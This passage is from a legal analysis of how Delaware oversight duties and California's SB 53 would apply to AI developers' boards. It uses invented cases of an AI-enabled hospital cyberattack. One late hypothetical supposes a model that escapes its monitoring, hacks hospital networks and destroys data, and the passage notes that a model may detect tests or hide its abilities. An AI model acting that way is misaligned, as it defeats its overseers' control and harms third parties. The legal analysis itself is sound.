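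OpenAI's directors have less freedom on safety. In October 2025, the company committed to Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters. A board that knowingly put revenue ahead of safety would therefore have a serious legal problem. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and directors could sincerely disagree about whether a risky release serves it.

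Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Now that Anthropic is listed, a single pension fund could easily qualify. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need a stake worth billions of dollars.

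A compliance duty gives directors a rule that the company either follows or breaks, such as a promise to run a test before release. The balancing duty specifies whose interests directors must consider but leaves most of the decision to them. A board would breach it by never considering the people its models might harm, but usually not by approving a dangerous release after carefully considering those people.

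## How would the three readings decide concrete cases, and what losses would they reach?

To make the three readings easier to compare, the five invented cases below keep the disaster the same and change only the board's conduct. In each, criminals subscribe to a frontier model, tell it to extort money from hospital chains, and leave it running over a weekend. The model picks its own targets, breaks into their networks and destroys research data worth $1.5 billion. Its developer, a Delaware corporation that both statutes cover, settles with the hospitals for $2 billion. A shareholder then brings a derivative suit against the directors, who are protected by the company's charter from paying damages for carelessness.

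Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the cyberattack can count towards catastrophic risk because the criminals left the model to act on its own. If they had directed the attack step by step, it would not have counted, however much it cost. The destroyed data counts as damage because the statute covers intangible as well as tangible property.

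The outcomes below are predictions about whether a claim would survive a motion to dismiss, which is where most oversight claims end.

### No framework

In January the company's general counsel tells the board that the law requires a safety framework. The directors agree to deal with it after the next launch but never return to the subject, and the attack comes in November.

The developer has broken its duty to write, implement and publish a framework, and the directors knew about the duty. Failing to correct a known violation for ten months is good evidence of bad faith. The claim is strong on all three readings, because even the narrow reading covers a missing document.

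The intermediate reading is harder to apply here, though, because a company with no framework has promised nothing. To claim more than a failure to produce the document, the shareholder would have to argue that the duty to "implement" a framework required the company to have some working protocols against catastrophic risk. On the broad reading, the shareholder could argue directly that the board neglected the risk itself.

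### A skipped test that the board knew about

This developer has a framework in which it promises to test, before every release, whether the new model can break into a well-defended network by itself. If the model can, the company will hold it back until its safeguards stop such attacks. Managers skip the test to meet a launch date. The head of safety tells the board that the test was skipped a week before the launch, and the directors let the launch go ahead. The company admits in its transparency report that it didn't run the test.

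The developer has broken its framework-compliance duty, and the directors knew. The claim still fails on the narrow reading, because the company's documents are complete and truthful. The claim is strong on the intermediate reading. In *Clovis*, the nearest precedent, the Delaware courts let a claim proceed against directors who allegedly ignored departures from the company's own trial protocol. The broad reading gives the same result and adds little.

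Now suppose the managers skip the test and don't tell the board. The developer has still broken the law and may owe a penalty, but the directors can't have knowingly ignored something they never heard about. In the SolarWinds case, a security strategist warned executives about the company's defences and complained when he resigned that they hadn't made the changes he wanted. The Delaware Court of Chancery did not hold this against the directors, partly because nothing showed that the board knew about it.

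The shareholder's fallback would be an information-systems claim. That claim would be plausible on the intermediate and broad readings if the directors had never set up a way to learn whether the company was following its framework. It would fail if they had received regular compliance reports that managers had falsified.

The managers are a more obvious target, since the Delaware courts recognised in the *McDonald's* case that officers also have a duty of oversight. But the claim belongs to the company, and directors who did nothing wrong can decide impartially whether to sue a manager who deceived them. In *McDonald's*, the court dismissed the whole suit within weeks of recognising the claim against the head of human resources, because the directors were unlikely to be liable. An honest board could still sue its managers, but a shareholder probably couldn't sue them on the company's behalf.

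### A weak framework, followed exactly

This developer promises only that a member of its safety staff will review each model's hacking ability before release. Someone spends an afternoon on the review and approves the model. The directors have read a consultant's memo that ranks their framework the weakest in the industry. They discuss the memo and decide to keep the framework.

If the framework has enough content to qualify as one under the statutes, the developer has broken no duty. The directors knew that the safeguards were weak, but they knew this as a business risk, like the warnings about a risky investment that failed to support a claim in B. Riley. The claim fails on the narrow and intermediate readings.

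It would probably fail on the broad reading too. A judge could check whether the directors had paid attention to the risk, and they had. To go further, the judge would have to invent a safety standard and then find that the directors knew they were falling short of it.

### A high risk reported as low

The company's scientists tell the board that the new model is quite likely to carry out a catastrophic attack if somebody sets it loose. The sales department warns that large customers won't sign contracts if the transparency report includes the scientists' finding. The directors approve a report that calls the risk low.

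The shareholder has a strong case on every reading. The developer has broken the ban on false statements, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply because the directors knew the statement was false. They also approved it, so the shareholder can bring a Massey claim, which alleges that directors decided to break the law, as well as a claim for poor oversight.

The directors' best defence would be the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. If the scientists had warned only that criminals would use the model as an assistant while directing every step of an attack themselves, the company might have been right to call the *catastrophic* risk from cyberattacks low.

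### A promise withdrawn in time

Suppose another developer has promised the same network test that managers skipped in the earlier case. The test is scheduled, and the scientists expect it to show that the model can break into a network. On Monday the board votes, on legal advice, to remove the test from the framework. The company publishes the new version that afternoon and justifies the change by saying that none of its competitors runs such a test. It releases the model on Friday.

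The developer has broken no duty, because its directors withdrew the promise before the company could break it. The claim therefore fails on the narrow and intermediate readings, even though these directors knew at least as much about the danger as the directors who let their managers skip the test, and the hospitals suffer the same attack.

The broad reading gives the shareholder a better argument here than against the weak framework, because the board removed a safeguard it expected to work. The directors could reply that they considered the risk carefully and that no law forbade them to accept it, and it is hard to say who would win.

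However, the justification has to be honest. If the company had written that the test was "no longer scientifically useful" when the directors' emails showed that they only wanted to avoid a bad result, it would have misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, and even the narrow reading would cover that.

| Invented case | Duty broken | What the directors knew | Narrow reading | Intermediate reading | Broad reading |
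|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | To write, implement and publish one | The law required one | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Skipped test, board told | To follow the framework | Managers had skipped the test | Fails | Strong | Strong |
| Skipped test, board not told | To follow the framework | Nothing about the test | Fails | Fails, unless the board had no way of hearing about compliance | Fails, unless the board had no way of hearing about compliance |
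| Weak framework, followed exactly | None | The safeguards were thin | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| High risk reported as low | Not to make false statements | The scientists rated the risk high | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Promise withdrawn in time | None | The model would probably show it could break in | Fails | Fails | Uncertain |

### From the violation to the $2 billion

Even a strong claim may recover less than $2 billion. California could collect at most $1 million for one skipped test. The directors would argue that the violation cost the company only that penalty, and that the criminals caused the rest of the loss.

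Delaware law doesn't limit the company's recovery to the penalty. In the Fox case, Laster wrote that a company can recover from the people who knowingly caused it "to violate the law and suffer harm". The main harm in that case is a settlement with a private company, not a fine. Caremark also paid private parties. According to *In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), it paid $98.5 million to private insurers, in addition to $29 million in criminal fines and its civil settlements with the government. Shareholders can clearly ask for more than the fine, though they haven't won a judgment for such losses in either case.

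Plaintiffs do have to connect the larger sum to the directors' breach. A Delaware court explained this in a 2018 decision about a financing deal at Basho, a software company. Formally, a plaintiff only needs to prove that the defendant owed a fiduciary duty and breached it. But to get a meaningful remedy, the plaintiff must also show harm, or a benefit the defendant wrongly took, and a "sufficiently convincing causal linkage" between the breach and the remedy. Otherwise the judge may award only nominal damages, a token sum.

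In his 1996 account of oversight claims, Allen also thought shareholders would have to prove that the board's failure was the proximate cause of the loss, meaning a close enough cause for the law to recognise. But he noted that under another Delaware decision the directors might have to disprove it instead. Who has the burden of proof could decide a case about AI, where experts may disagree about what a test would have found.

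Delaware judges calculate damages generously once they have found disloyalty, but they won't award money for a loss that would have happened anyway. In *Thorpe v. CERBCO* (1996), a buyer approached a company about purchasing one of its businesses, and the two brothers who controlled the company tried to sell the buyer their own shares instead. The Delaware Supreme Court found the brothers disloyal but refused to award damages for the lost sale, because they could lawfully have used their votes to block it. They had to give up the $75,000 the buyer had paid them and cover some of the company's expenses.

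### When the missing test would have caught the danger

The shareholder whose company skipped the network test has a good chance of proving causation. If the test would have shown that the model could break into a network by itself, the framework would have required the company to hold the model back until its safeguards stopped such attacks. The criminals then couldn't have used it that weekend, and the company wouldn't have had to pay the hospitals.

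An expert might even be able to run the test after the disaster, if the developer has kept a copy of the model and its safeguards. In most disputes about what a board should have done, nobody can test so directly what would have happened otherwise.

It wouldn't help the directors much to reply that the criminals would have used a rival's model instead, though that might well be true. A derivative suit is about the developer's loss, and in that case the hospitals would still have lost their data but would have sued the rival.

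*Thorpe* suggests a better reply. The directors could say that if the model had failed the test, they would have loosened the framework and released the model anyway. The statutes allow this, so the directors, like the brothers, would have had a lawful way to reach the same result. The shareholder could answer that the brothers only had to vote no, whereas the directors would have had to publish a justification for dropping a test that their model had just failed. A judge would have to decide whether the directors would really have done so.

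There is no link if the company skipped an unrelated test. Suppose the board heard that managers had skipped a test of whether the model could help design a pathogen. That test would have revealed nothing about hacking hospitals. The claim might not even survive a motion to dismiss. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog points out that the court in the second Boeing case required a red flag to be "sufficiently similar" to the later disaster, and Debevoise likewise reads the decision as requiring warnings closely related to the harm. In the SolarWinds case, Glasscock also faulted the shareholders for not explaining what the board could have done to prevent the attack.

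### When the report was only late

Suppose the developer ran every promised test, and its only violation was to send the state a quarterly risk summary three weeks late. The directors knew about the deadline and let it pass. Even if the summary had arrived on time, officials would have had no power under either statute to stop the release, so the attack would almost certainly have happened anyway. The company might recover the penalty and the cost of dealing with the attorney general, but not the $2 billion.

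A late incident report could matter more. If the model had already carried out an attack serious enough to count as a critical safety incident, and the company had hidden it, a prompt report might have given officials time to warn other hospitals. The shareholder would need evidence that officials would have issued the warning and that the hospitals could have acted on it before the weekend.

The false report that called a high risk low is harder to judge. The criminals didn't attack the hospitals because of anything the company wrote about safety. But if the directors' emails show that they would have cancelled the release rather than publish an honest report, the lie led to the release, and the shareholder could make a good case for the full $2 billion. Without such evidence, the lie may have caused only smaller losses, such as the penalty, lawsuits by misled investors, and payments to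 customers who trusted the report.

If the company had no framework, nobody can say for certain what it would have promised. The directors could argue that it would have published a weak framework, followed it, and suffered the same attack. The shareholder would have a much better answer if someone found an abandoned draft that included the network test.

### Profits and bonuses

Breaking the law can also make a company money. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), a law review article, lists how to calculate damages in that situation as one of the issues in oversight suits. If skipping the test let the developer launch two months early and earn an extra $300 million, the directors would argue that the company's net loss was only $1.7 billion. A judge might refuse to subtract the $300 million, since Delaware law doesn't let directors justify illegal conduct by its profits.

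The company might also recover money that an executive gained personally. If the chief executive knowingly dropped the test to earn a $20 million bonus for launching on time, a judge could order repayment even if the test would have changed nothing. The brothers in *Thorpe* had to give up their $75,000 even though they hadn't caused the loss of the sale.

A judgment for the full $2 billion would still be very hard to collect. Few directors have that much money, and the settlement over Boeing's crashes, one of the largest ever in a derivative suit, was less than an eighth of that amount.

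### If nobody ordered the attack

The skipped-test case changes if the cause is misalignment instead of misuse. Suppose the company promises in its framework that, before using a model extensively in-house, it will test whether the model tries to get around its monitoring. Managers skip this test, the head of safety tells the board, and the directors do nothing. While writing software inside the company, the model escapes its monitoring, breaks into the hospitals' networks to take over their computers, and destroys the data in the process.

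The developer has broken the same duty to follow its framework, so the claim is still strong on the intermediate reading. It is even weaker than before on the narrow reading, because the developer neither released the model nor assessed the risk and so may not have owed anyone a report before the attack.

The directors also lose the argument that somebody else committed the crime, which makes it easier to connect the disaster to the board.

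It is harder to prove that the missing test would have prevented the disaster. A model in a hacking test either gets into the network or doesn't, although it might hide its ability. A test for misalignment is less reliable because the model may detect the test and behave well. If an expert runs the missing test after the disaster and the model passes, the directors will say that the company would have used the model anyway.

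The shareholder's case also depends on the framework's wording. If the framework only committed the company to "assess" misalignment, the company could have run the test, seen the model fail, and kept using it without breaking that commitment. The shareholder would need the framework to also commit the company to restricting a model that failed.

### What lawyers have predicted

Bongiorno and colleagues, three lawyers at WilmerHale, wrote in May 2026 that the question of how Delaware law will treat failures to oversee AI "remains unanswered". No court appears to have answered it since, so every outcome in the table is an inference from cases about other industries.

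The commentary from Stanford Law School on self-modifying AI comes closer to predicting results, because its reasoning about what directors know also applies to these cases. The commentator compares a board whose lawyers never mentioned SB 53 with a board that heard about the law and ignored it, and thinks only the second has "a bad faith problem". On that view, the directors who postponed the framework have a bad faith problem. The directors who learned of the skipped test probably have one too, because the commentator thinks a shareholder can plead bad faith against a board that was told of a specific danger and went ahead without adequate controls. Directors whose managers hid the test from them do not have this problem.

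Stanford Law School's post treats a failure to report to the state as one factor in a detailed factual record, "not as independent grounds for oversight liability", so a late report would carry little weight. That seems right for a report that was merely late, but it is too cautious for directors who knowingly hide an incident, because the concealment would itself be the violation they ignored. The post also treats SB 53 mainly as a law about publishing and reporting. It doesn't discuss the penalty for breaking a framework, so it offers little help in choosing between the narrow and intermediate readings.

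The commentator would probably side with the directors on the weak framework. According to the post, lacking a particular safeguard isn't by itself a systematic failure of oversight, and voluntary standards only help a judge decide whether the company had some reasonable system.

The post's advice about labels is less convincing. The commentator takes SolarWinds to mean that a general counsel should present AI safety to the board as a compliance obligation, not a business risk. But Glasscock asked whether SolarWinds had broken a law, not what its lawyers called the risk. The label would matter instead because directors whose own lawyer has told them that the framework is legally binding can hardly say later that they didn't know.

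The post also makes two mistakes that don't affect its reasoning about bad faith. It gives the wrong case number for SolarWinds (the correct number is 2021-0940-SG), and it says that SB 53's penalties may come from California's Office of Emergency Services, when only the attorney general can seek them.

The commentator suspects that a mid-sized logistics company whose routing software rewrites itself could make a cleaner test case than a frontier AI lab. That company wouldn't be subject to SB 53 unless it had trained a frontier model. If Delaware's first ruling on AI oversight involved such a company, the judge would have no reason to decide how far the duty to follow a safety framework extends.
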